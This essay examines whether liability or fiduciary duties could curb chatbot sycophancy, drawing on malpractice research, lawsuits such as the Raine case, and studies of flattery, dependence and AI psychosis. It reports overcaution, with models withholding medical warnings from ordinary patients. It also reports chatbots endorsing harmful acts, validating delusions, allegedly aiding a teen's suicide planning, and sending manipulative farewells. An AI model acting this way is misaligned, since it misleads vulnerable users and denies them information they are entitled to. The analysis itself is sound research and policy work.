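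A smaller study, *Emergency physician practice changes after being named in a malpractice claim* (Carlson et al., 2019), compared 65 emergency physicians who had faced a claim with 140 similar colleagues who had not. It found no significant change in the intensity or speed of care. The accused doctors' patient satisfaction scores rose by 6.5 percentile ranks, and by 10.5 among those accused of missing a diagnosis. The two studies had different results on whether doctors provide more treatment after a claim, and Carroll's has far more data.

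Carlson's result on satisfaction suggests that liability can also give doctors a reason to please patients, since unhappy patients are more likely to sue. Some of this may be an improvement, if it means listening and explaining. Since 2000, the physician Gerald Hickson has run a program that shows high-risk doctors how much dissatisfaction they cause. He told Relias Media, for *Identify, Counsel EPs Frequently Targeted in Med/Mal Suits*, that about 75 percent of them change how they practice. This is his own account of his program, but it suggests that colleagues can correct a doctor's conduct by showing him evidence of it, without a court or a large payment.

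### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from liability. Its "positive" form is ordering tests and treatments that patients do not need, and its "negative" form is avoiding risky procedures or patients, including some patients they could have helped.

The military study gives the clearest estimate of the cost, since inpatient spending was 5 percent lower without liability and the extra spending under liability appears to have brought no measurable benefit. Carroll and colleagues found a smaller effect from individual accusations, which raised overall emergency department spending in Florida by about 1 percent. NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* cautions that the researchers could not observe patients' health afterward, so some of the added care may have been worthwhile.

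What happens to patients whom doctors turn away is harder to know. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?*, studied surgery for a type of shoulder fracture. In states with lower liability pressure, additional surgery was associated with both more successful treatment and more deaths. Surgeons there may have operated on frailer patients, some of whom benefited and some of whom died. If so, a stricter regime would have protected some patients and denied others a useful operation.

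Reducing physicians' liability does not reliably reduce their fear of it. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* reports that 68 percent of physicians in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practiced defensively, compared with 64 percent in the five with the lowest. Courtemanche and Garuccio likewise found no consistent drop in diagnostic testing after states limited lawsuits, although Frakes and Gruber found a large drop under full immunity.

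Defensive medicine can also give patients exactly what they want. The man with back pain would like a scan, and a doctor who fears missing a rare tumor would like one too. Liability and satisfaction scores then push the same way, toward a test that he probably does not need. They conflict when the agreeable choice is also the dangerous one, as with the doubled opioid dose. So liability could restrain pleasing care only where it created a visible risk of injury, and even there it depended on several conditions that American medicine met unevenly:

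- A defined standard of care, so that a doctor can tell beforehand which requests to refuse and a court can tell afterward whether he should have.
- An injury that someone can trace to the doctor's decision. A broken hip after a doubled dose is easier to trace than the effects of years of unnecessary reassurance.
- An identifiable person who owes the patient a duty and cannot pass it to someone else.
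- A body that can withdraw the right to practice, and that does so when the warning signs accumulate.
- Insurance that costs more after careless conduct. Hospitals often face this, but individual doctors seldom do.
- A sanction larger than the gain from pleasing, even after allowing for the small chance that it is ever imposed.

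## Three views of the pressure on developers

Malpractice liability restrained doctors only under certain conditions, including a penalty larger than the gain from pleasing patients. Lawyers, scholars and companies disagree about whether chatbot developers face such a penalty and whether they should. Plaintiffs' lawyers and some scholars of product liability think the risk of liability is already changing how companies design chatbots, or soon will. Other scholars think lawsuits come too late and address the wrong behavior, so they want the law to set duties in advance. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death in the best-known case, and critics of AI liability doubt that individual tragedies are a good guide to governing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

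These camps overlap. Several of the people suing developers also want regulation, and some opponents of new AI laws defend ordinary lawsuits.

### Making developers pay

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents brought the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gained his trust while helping with his homework, encouraged his most negative thoughts and helped him plan his death. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the suit concerns GPT-4o's ordinary behavior. The family says OpenAI designed that model to engage users above all else, chiefly through constant validation.

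Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, says OpenAI and Sam Altman "prioritized market share over safety". If he is right about the motive, a large enough financial cost could change that choice. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project and the family's co-counsel, argues that a company should face consequences for what ChatGPT did to Adam, just as a person would. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised the plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the death the inevitable outcome of an industry that competes for users' attention and intimacy. She therefore sees the suit as a way to change incentives well beyond OpenAI.

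Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that although liability arises only after an injury, a company that expects to pay will test its product and add safeguards before launch. In economic theory, the company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose that making a chatbot less flattering would cost its developer $10 million a year in lost business and prevent 20 injuries, each worth $2 million in damages. A developer that pays for every injury saves $40 million by making the change. One that pays for only one injury in ten saves $4 million, so it has no financial reason to bother. The change is worth making for the developer only if

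cost of the change < injuries prevented × damages per injury × share of injuries it pays for

In medicine the last number was low because few negligently injured patients sued. Plaintiffs' lawyers can raise it by bringing more cases, and juries can raise the damages.

Sharkey is optimistic because product liability has adapted to new technology before. In the early 20th century, courts began to let people injured by a defective car sue its manufacturer, even if they had bought it from a dealer or not bought it at all. Mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability, since consumers could not inspect what happened in a factory. She argues that courts should treat AI as a product too, even though it is intangible, because of the scale of harm it can cause. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a family's product claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI proceed.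 Jain said she hoped the ruling would make Silicon Valley "pump the brakes", according to New India Abroad's *Meetali Jain leads landmark case against Google, AI firm after teen's death*.

Lawsuits also produce information, which Sharkey considers essential for a technology as opaque as AI. She compares chatbots with prescription drugs, which go through trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them but can have dangers that appear only when a larger and more varied population takes them. Lawsuits uncover some of those dangers and give the drug company a reason to keep looking for others. The FDA can then use what the company learns to impose new requirements. A chatbot may also pass every test before release and still behave badly after months of conversation with a lonely teenager. Sharkey concludes that a developer cannot test its model once, document the effort and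 disclaim responsibility for what happens later.

Much of the information comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The Raines' lawyers expect to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o and that Ilya Sutskever, a senior researcher, quit over it. In Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, said such documents can show how companies trade safety against engagement and revenue. Outsiders would otherwise have to infer those choices from a chatbot's behavior. The institute is working with Tech Justice Law Project on guides to discovery for lawyers who bring these cases.

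Defense lawyers also see discovery as a serious risk. In their chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe how internal deliberations, test data and early drafts of safety language emerge before trial. Plaintiffs can then tell jurors a simple story about a company that knew people would trust its product and put speed first. The guide (Chambers, 2026) warns that defendants may eventually win on the law and still face significant exposure long before trial. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that suits can exert pressure without a verdict, and it comes from people who have no reason to favor plaintiffs.

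The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* lists early results of the suit. Adam's father testified to the Senate, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited the boy's death in a letter to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor their chatbots' effects on children. These results show that the suit gained political attention, but not that any model became less sycophantic. OpenAI also announced new parental controls after the family sued, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Parents can limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if one may be in distress. These controls are useful but do little about a chatbot that tells adults what they want to hear.

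Few of these advocates would leave everything to the courts. Sharkey wants safety review before release and liability afterward, as with drugs, and sees lawsuits as a stopgap while regulators learn what to require. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* proposes that the law treat AI as a product but give developers who meet risk-management standards some protection from liability. Tech Justice Law Project has endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies under federal law.

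### Setting duties in advance

Suppose a man shows a chatbot the manuscript of his mediocre novel. The chatbot calls it brilliant, and he spends another year on it before every agent turns it down. A court probably wouldn't award him damages for the lost year, and he may not even connect it with the praise, which he enjoyed at the time.

Sharkey notes that product liability typically deals with physical injury or damage to property. Flattery of this kind, however common, causes neither. The market can't be relied on to punish it either. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, points out that users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, but that this works poorly when the harm is hard to detect. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes research in which people found sycophantic answers as neutral as balanced ones, trusted them more and were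 more likely to return.

Several legal scholars would therefore impose duties on developers that apply before anyone is hurt. The most influential version comes from Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, who developed it for companies that collect personal data. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) starts from the legal idea of a fiduciary, someone trusted to manage something valuable for another person. A fiduciary owes that person care, meaning competence and attention, and loyalty, meaning that he must not use his position to benefit himself at her expense. He usually has to avoid conflicts of interest and may have to disclose how he handles what she entrusted to him.

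An information fiduciary is someone who owes fiduciary duties because of the sensitive information they hold. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are the standard examples. Balkin (2015) emphasizes that their clients depend on them and cannot easily monitor their work. He argues that some online companies are in a similar position and should owe similar duties even if their terms of service promise nothing.

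His theory also addressed First Amendment objections. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets generally cannot claim a constitutional right to do so, although a stranger who learned the same facts might, because the lawyer's relationship with the client creates a duty that outweighs the lawyer's interest in speaking. Balkin would tailor a company's duties to the kind of trust and dependence its service creates, regardless of the company's size, so a search engine need not owe its users everything a psychotherapist owes patients. Because legislatures may struggle to draw these lines, he also took up a suggestion by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that companies could accept the role voluntarily in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

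Balkin's proposal mostly concerned what companies do with personal information, while sycophancy concerns what they tell people. He did see the connection, warning in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that a company's own ideology, or its ties to outsiders who want to influence users, could quietly distort its advice. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later defined loyalty as a ban on designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with a trusting person's best interests. Their version covers sycophancy more naturally, because a reward signal that favors pleasing answers is part of a tool's design.

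The idea never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), William Marks attributes this to the fact that social media platforms had no defined purpose on their users' behalf, and that users delegated little to them and did not trust them in the way fiduciary law requires. But companies now market chatbots as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages that kind of trust. Marks would have the duty of loyalty forbid companies to exploit users' emotional reliance, and would not let them disclaim that duty in their terms of service. He thinks courts can begin without new legislation, because judges have long decided case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary.

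In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Jacob Erickson, a researcher at Vassar College, bases the duty on design instead. He argues that a company that makes its chatbot seem attentive and understanding, like a human adviser, should accept an adviser's responsibilities. One objection is that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer does not offer guidance on every part of a person's life or adapt to her psychology, and that the duty would in any case fall on the company. He also rejects the objection that the duty is impractical, because law firms and medical offices could make the same complaint and yet manage to comply.

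### How loyalty would apply to a flattering answer

Consider again the woman who asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot congratulates her on her courage and barely mentions the risk. Someone applying a duty of loyalty would have to settle four matters:

1. Whether the developer owes her the duty. Marks would look at how the company markets and designs the chatbot, how the chatbot presents itself in conversation and how she actually relies on it. The case is strongest for a product sold as a financial adviser, and weaker where she credits it with an authority it never claimed.
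2. Whether their interests conflict. She needs to know that she could lose everything. The developer benefits if she likes the answer, rates it highly and returns the next day.
3. Whether the developer put its own interest first. The weights it gave to different rewards, and its reasons for choosing one version over another, would be the best evidence. An honest mistake about restaurants would not be disloyal.
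4. What a loyal answer would have contained. Erickson wants a chatbot to admit uncertainty and gently challenge a user's impulses. It could explain the risk, ask what she would live on if the restaurant failed and still admire her loyalty to her friend.

Erickson regards a fiduciary as an adviser, not a moral authority, so the loyal chatbot would not have to forbid the investment or refuse to discuss it. He would also let a chatbot give people information about vaping or gambling, along with a warning. Developers could still seek engagement, provided that they put the user's interests first.

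Loyalty differs from negligence mainly in what counts as the wrong:

| What happens | Negligence | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes an honest mistake, and she loses her savings | Possible claim if the developer was careless, though courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss | No breach |
| The developer put approval above her interests, the chatbot flatters her, and she loses her savings | Possible claim, with the same restriction | Breach |
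| The same flattery, but she keeps her money | No claim without an injury | Breach, though she may have little to recover |

The last row shows why a duty of loyalty appeals to people worried about everyday flattery. But a woman who enjoyed the answer and lost nothing has no more reason to sue for disloyalty than for negligence, so someone else would have to look for the breach.

Disclosure would not solve this. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), argues that disclosing a conflict of interest helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to turn to. The brief is about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping, but the point applies at least as well to advice. Even if a notice warned the woman that the chatbot may be trying to please her, she would not know which parts of its answer to discount.

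Mandatory testing might do better. *Designed to Agree*, a Stanford Law School blog post, proposes giving a model the same facts and neutral task twice, changing only what the user seems to want. Testers compare the conclusions, the confidence and the recommended action. Then they change a fact that should matter and check that the answer changes. The woman should get the same assessment whether she sounds eager or neutral about the restaurant, but a worse one if her friend has already bankrupted two others. A model that always disagrees also fails, which stops developers from replacing flattery with reflexive criticism. Testers repeat this over whole conversations, since a model can pass on one question but drift toward the user's view over many. A developer would hold back a model that failed.

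The proposal grew out of an unusual lawsuit. According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer refused, she asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She fired her lawyers and filed dozens of court documents with ChatGPT's help. Nippon then sued OpenAI, partly for practicing law without a license. The person ChatGPT allegedly flattered did not complain, and the suit exists only because the flattery cost Nippon money. The post adds that a judge is poorly placed to write the measurable criteria that an order to redesign ChatGPT would need.

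Other proposals borrow from the rules for professions and personal relationships. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove points out that doctors and therapists need licenses and owe fiduciary duties, while chatbots that give medical advice have neither. He quotes the law professor Nita Farahany's objection that people are transferring their trust from accountable institutions to systems that explicitly disclaim accountability. Tech Justice Law Project reports in *Ensuring AI Safety* that it urged the FDA in October 2026 to regulate health chatbots as medical devices.

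Clare Huntington, a family law scholar at Columbia, would add protections against abuse in intimate relationships. According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she thinks notices reminding users that they are talking to a machine don't address the larger danger that people become attached to it anyway. She wants regulators to ask whether users can easily leave. The same article cites a 2025 study of 1,200 farewell messages from chatbots, more than a third of which used emotional manipulation to keep the user from going. A rule against such messages would be easier to write and enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

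Some supporters of strong regulation distrust the fiduciary idea. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen answered Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They doubted that the idea could resolve the conflict between users' interests and business models that depend on surveillance, and feared it would distract lawmakers from tougher measures. A similar doubt applies to chatbots, since a developer that calls itself loyal may still depend on daily use for its income.

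### The case against lawsuits

OpenAI's defense begins with the facts of the individual case. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls such cases tragic and complex and argues that the Raines' complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI maintains that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, called it disingenuous to shift responsibility in this way. The referrals may help either side, since they show both that the safeguards repeatedly worked and that the conversations continued after ChatGPT had detected the danger.

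OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in such a large group would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them or helped them a little, so a death after long conversations with a chatbot cannot by itself show that the product makes people less safe. But even a small risk matters at this scale. An agreeable style that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of these people would seriously harm 120.

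Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, adds that the harm depends on what chatbots replace. A distressed person who did not ask ChatGPT for advice might have talked to a wise friend, found a worse forum or kept silent. Lawsuits give a lopsided picture because the families of people who died can sue, while nobody sues over a crisis that a chatbot helped prevent. This is a good reason not to estimate a product's overall effect from complaints, but a weaker reason to dismiss a particular claim, since a car company can be liable for a faulty brake even if its cars save lives overall.

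Critics also expect liability to make chatbots too cautious. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He did not blame the lawsuit, and he announced that the company would relax the restrictions. The FTC cited liability more directly in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to the Stanford post, the agency worried that state liability rules press developers to alter accurate answers, and argued that steering a model toward undisclosed aims can deceive consumers. The post adds that the same logic could apply to a chatbot that secretly aims to keep people talking, though the FTC did not mention sycophancy.

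*Defensive AI*, by David Gringras, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, describes what such caution can look like. Gringras tested six leading models and found that they withheld medical information from ordinary users that they gave to people who identified themselves as physicians. In his example, a patient has persistent headaches, failing side vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot tells a physician to consider a tumor and order an urgent scan, but tells the patient that headaches are common and screens cause eye strain. The cautious answer also soothes the patient, and it may keep her from seeing a doctor. Gringras regards this as the chatbot's version of defensive medicine, but he concludes that it exposes developers to more liability, because a court could hold them responsible for starting to help and then suppressing a warning. His findings are evidence of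 over-caution, but he does not argue for shielding developers from lawsuits.

Liability could encourage surveillance as well. A company that must pay when it overlooks a crisis has a reason to monitor private conversations for signs of one. OpenAI's alerts to parents work only if the company analyzes what teenagers write. Enforcing separate rules for adults also requires a way to tell who is an adult. People who want both a duty to protect users and a duty of confidentiality, as many supporters of fiduciary law do, would have to decide which prevails when a user confides something alarming.

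The free-speech objection is that chatbots produce words, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for what readers do with words. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide that had led readers to poison themselves. Gringras answers that the publisher had not written the book, while an AI company controls how its model composes each answer. Tech Justice Law Project also rejects the industry's claim that chatbots are protected speech and beyond regulation, and argues that automated persuasion can itself threaten freedom of thought. In *The Relationships between Speech and Conduct* (2016), the free-speech scholar Jane Bambauer takes an intermediate position. She accepts Balkin's point that a relationship can justify restricting speech, but thinks it has limited implications for internet services.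 She wrote before modern chatbots, which have much closer relationships with their users than search engines do.

A successful lawsuit binds only the company that lost. If OpenAI made ChatGPT blunter after a verdict, users who prefer praise could move to a rival that had not been sued. A rule for the whole industry would remove that risk. Character.AI, which has settled families' claims over alleged injuries to minors, told Webb and Clayton (2026) that it would push other companies to adopt safety standards similar to its own. A company that has already paid for safeguards has an interest in making sure its competitors pay for them too.

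Other skeptics oppose special rules for AI but would keep the lawsuits. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legislators cannot predict how a fast-moving technology will develop, that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that outdated rules are hard to change. Dickinson would rely on general laws against fraud and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also favors existing law, under which companies can't escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Both arguments weigh against a new fiduciary statute for chatbots but would still allow the Raines to sue.

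### Where the views part

The three camps differ on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Harm: do agreeable answers leave users worse off than whatever they would otherwise have relied on, and does the damage extend beyond a small number of vulnerable people?
2. Liability in court: can plaintiffs prove that a chatbot's design was defective or careless and that it caused the injury, when a death may have many causes?
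3. The reach of regulation: can lawmakers and agencies restrain everyday flattery, or only simpler things such as missing notices and poor responses to a crisis?
4. Cost against gain: do damages, legal fees and lost reputation cost a developer more than it earns by pleasing its users?
5. Actual change: have developers made their models less sycophantic since April 2025, and if so, did exposure cause it?

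## Whether agreeable answers harm users

There is strong evidence that chatbots flatter their users. Controlled experiments also show that flattery shifts people's judgments, at least for a few minutes after a conversation. Whether flattery causes severe injury, such as psychosis or suicide, is far less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from case reports, hospital records and the chat logs of people who believe a chatbot harmed them.

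### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human judgments for the journal Science. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and the researchers gave them three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice on personal and social matters.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose authors had lost the vote.
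- 6,560 statements in which the user describes doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Another model, whose judgments the researchers had checked against those of human raters, decided whether each reply endorsed what the user had done. The endorsement rate was

replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

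People endorsed the action in 39 percent of the advice requests, and the models' endorsement rate was on average 48 percent higher. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the Reddit posts, although voters had not sided with the poster in any of them. The models endorsed harmful actions 47 percent of the time.

This calculation excluded replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions counted, so a rate of 47 percent means it explicitly endorsed about a tenth of those actions. That is still a lot of endorsements for forgery and deceit. The neutral replies may also be harmful, because when Cheng and colleagues tested neutral answers on people, participants often took them as approval.

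### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum. The voters had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the voters. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either sided with them or disapproved. All participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

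The table gives the difference between people who received the flattering answers and those who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
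| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. The effect of half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it came from a single conversation about a real quarrel from the participant's life. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

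Participants rated the flattering model's answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own view. A developer that trained on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologize. Telling readers that the reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not make it any less persuasive, so a notice saying this would probably not help much.

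The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares both an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a control condition. The ordinary chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leaning, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect in either direction. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on novices solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. On this evidence, much of the harm may come from chatbots failing to correct users. A user of a flattering chatbot might end up no worse informed than without it, but worse informed than if the chatbot had been candid.

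Cheng's participants answered within minutes, and the study did not check later whether they made up with the other person. No one knows who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. There is therefore good evidence that flattery changes judgments in the short term, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts or what repeated flattery does.

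### Warmth and accuracy

Making a reply friendlier did not change how much it swayed Cheng's participants when the content stayed the same. But training a model to be friendlier can also change the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the same information, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

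The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 percent of the questions, depending on the task. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably from the worst-affected models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement to a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, while the original model politely corrects the user.

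Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. A developer that relied on such tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI did with its own test questions in April 2025.

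No users took part, so the study is evidence about how models behave, not about harm. The warm style also included validating language, which is close to sycophancy. The study does not rule out that a developer might be able to train a model to be kind without training it to validate.

### Loneliness and dependence over a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the longest large trial of chatbot use. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the trial, participants answered questions about their loneliness, time with other people, emotional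 dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

The assigned conditions made little difference. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice version finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent (on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent. These small differences are hard to interpret because voice users spent more time chatting, and adjusting for that time removes any effect that voice had by making people chat longer.

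Heavy use had a more consistent association with harm. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so it could be a result of distress as well as a cause. One man might turn to ChatGPT because he lost his job in the second week, while another might enjoy the conversations so much that he stops seeing his friends and becomes lonely. Both would finish the month as lonely heavy users, and surveys at the start and end would not distinguish them.

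Longer-term studies have found evidence that poor well-being leads people to rely on chatbots, and also that chatbot use lowers well-being. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up their use had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. The nearly two-thirds who did not answer the second survey may have fared differently.

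There is also evidence of benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, in which 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These reports are no better evidence of cause than reports of harm are. The same paper cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games each day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

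None of these studies varied how sycophantic the chatbot was. Fang's trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. There is fairly strong evidence that chatbot use can accompany loneliness and dependence, but only weak evidence that sycophancy causes either.

### Delusions and psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not an established diagnosis, for cases that involve a chatbot. In a "delusional spiral", a user grows more certain of a false belief over many conversations in which the chatbot keeps agreeing.

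*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to show how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what he is told. An ideal reasoner updates his belief by a rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing "yes" if the idea is true / chance of hearing "yes" if it is false)

For example, a man might think there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that he has discovered a way to travel faster than light, and assume that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree if he is right as if he is wrong. Three agreeing answers would raise his odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and five would raise them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its answers carry no information and he should still be at 10 percent. In the simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them spiraled much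 less often, though still more often than users of a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to their views. The simulations show that this mechanism is possible, but they don't include data from real patients.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed about 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported delusional spirals. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, according to Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. All 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs show what happens in a spiral but not how many users enter one. *DelusionEval* (2026) later replayed parts of similar conversations to current chatbots and found that the chatbots still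 showed many of the same behaviors.

Doctors have also described individual patients. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report what they consider a new case of psychosis in a 26-year-old woman. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she hoped a chatbot could bring back her dead brother, and it assured her she was not crazy. Grief and lack of sleep may also have contributed to her illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They regard drugs as the main cause and the chatbot as one of several factors that made him worse.

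The best figures on how often psychosis is linked to chatbot use come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis they linked to using a chatbot, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Three raters read the notes and judged the chatbot's role, according to the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. In 64 percent of cases it had amplified existing symptoms, and in 21 percent it was the subject of the delusion, which leaves at most four patients in whom it might have set off new symptoms.

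About 61 percent of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent in a comparison group of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of strange experiences. Another possible explanation is that they are younger and use chatbots more.

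Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which the researchers connect with that model's sycophancy. But chatbot use was growing quickly in the same period and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it, so the number of recorded cases would probably have risen anyway.

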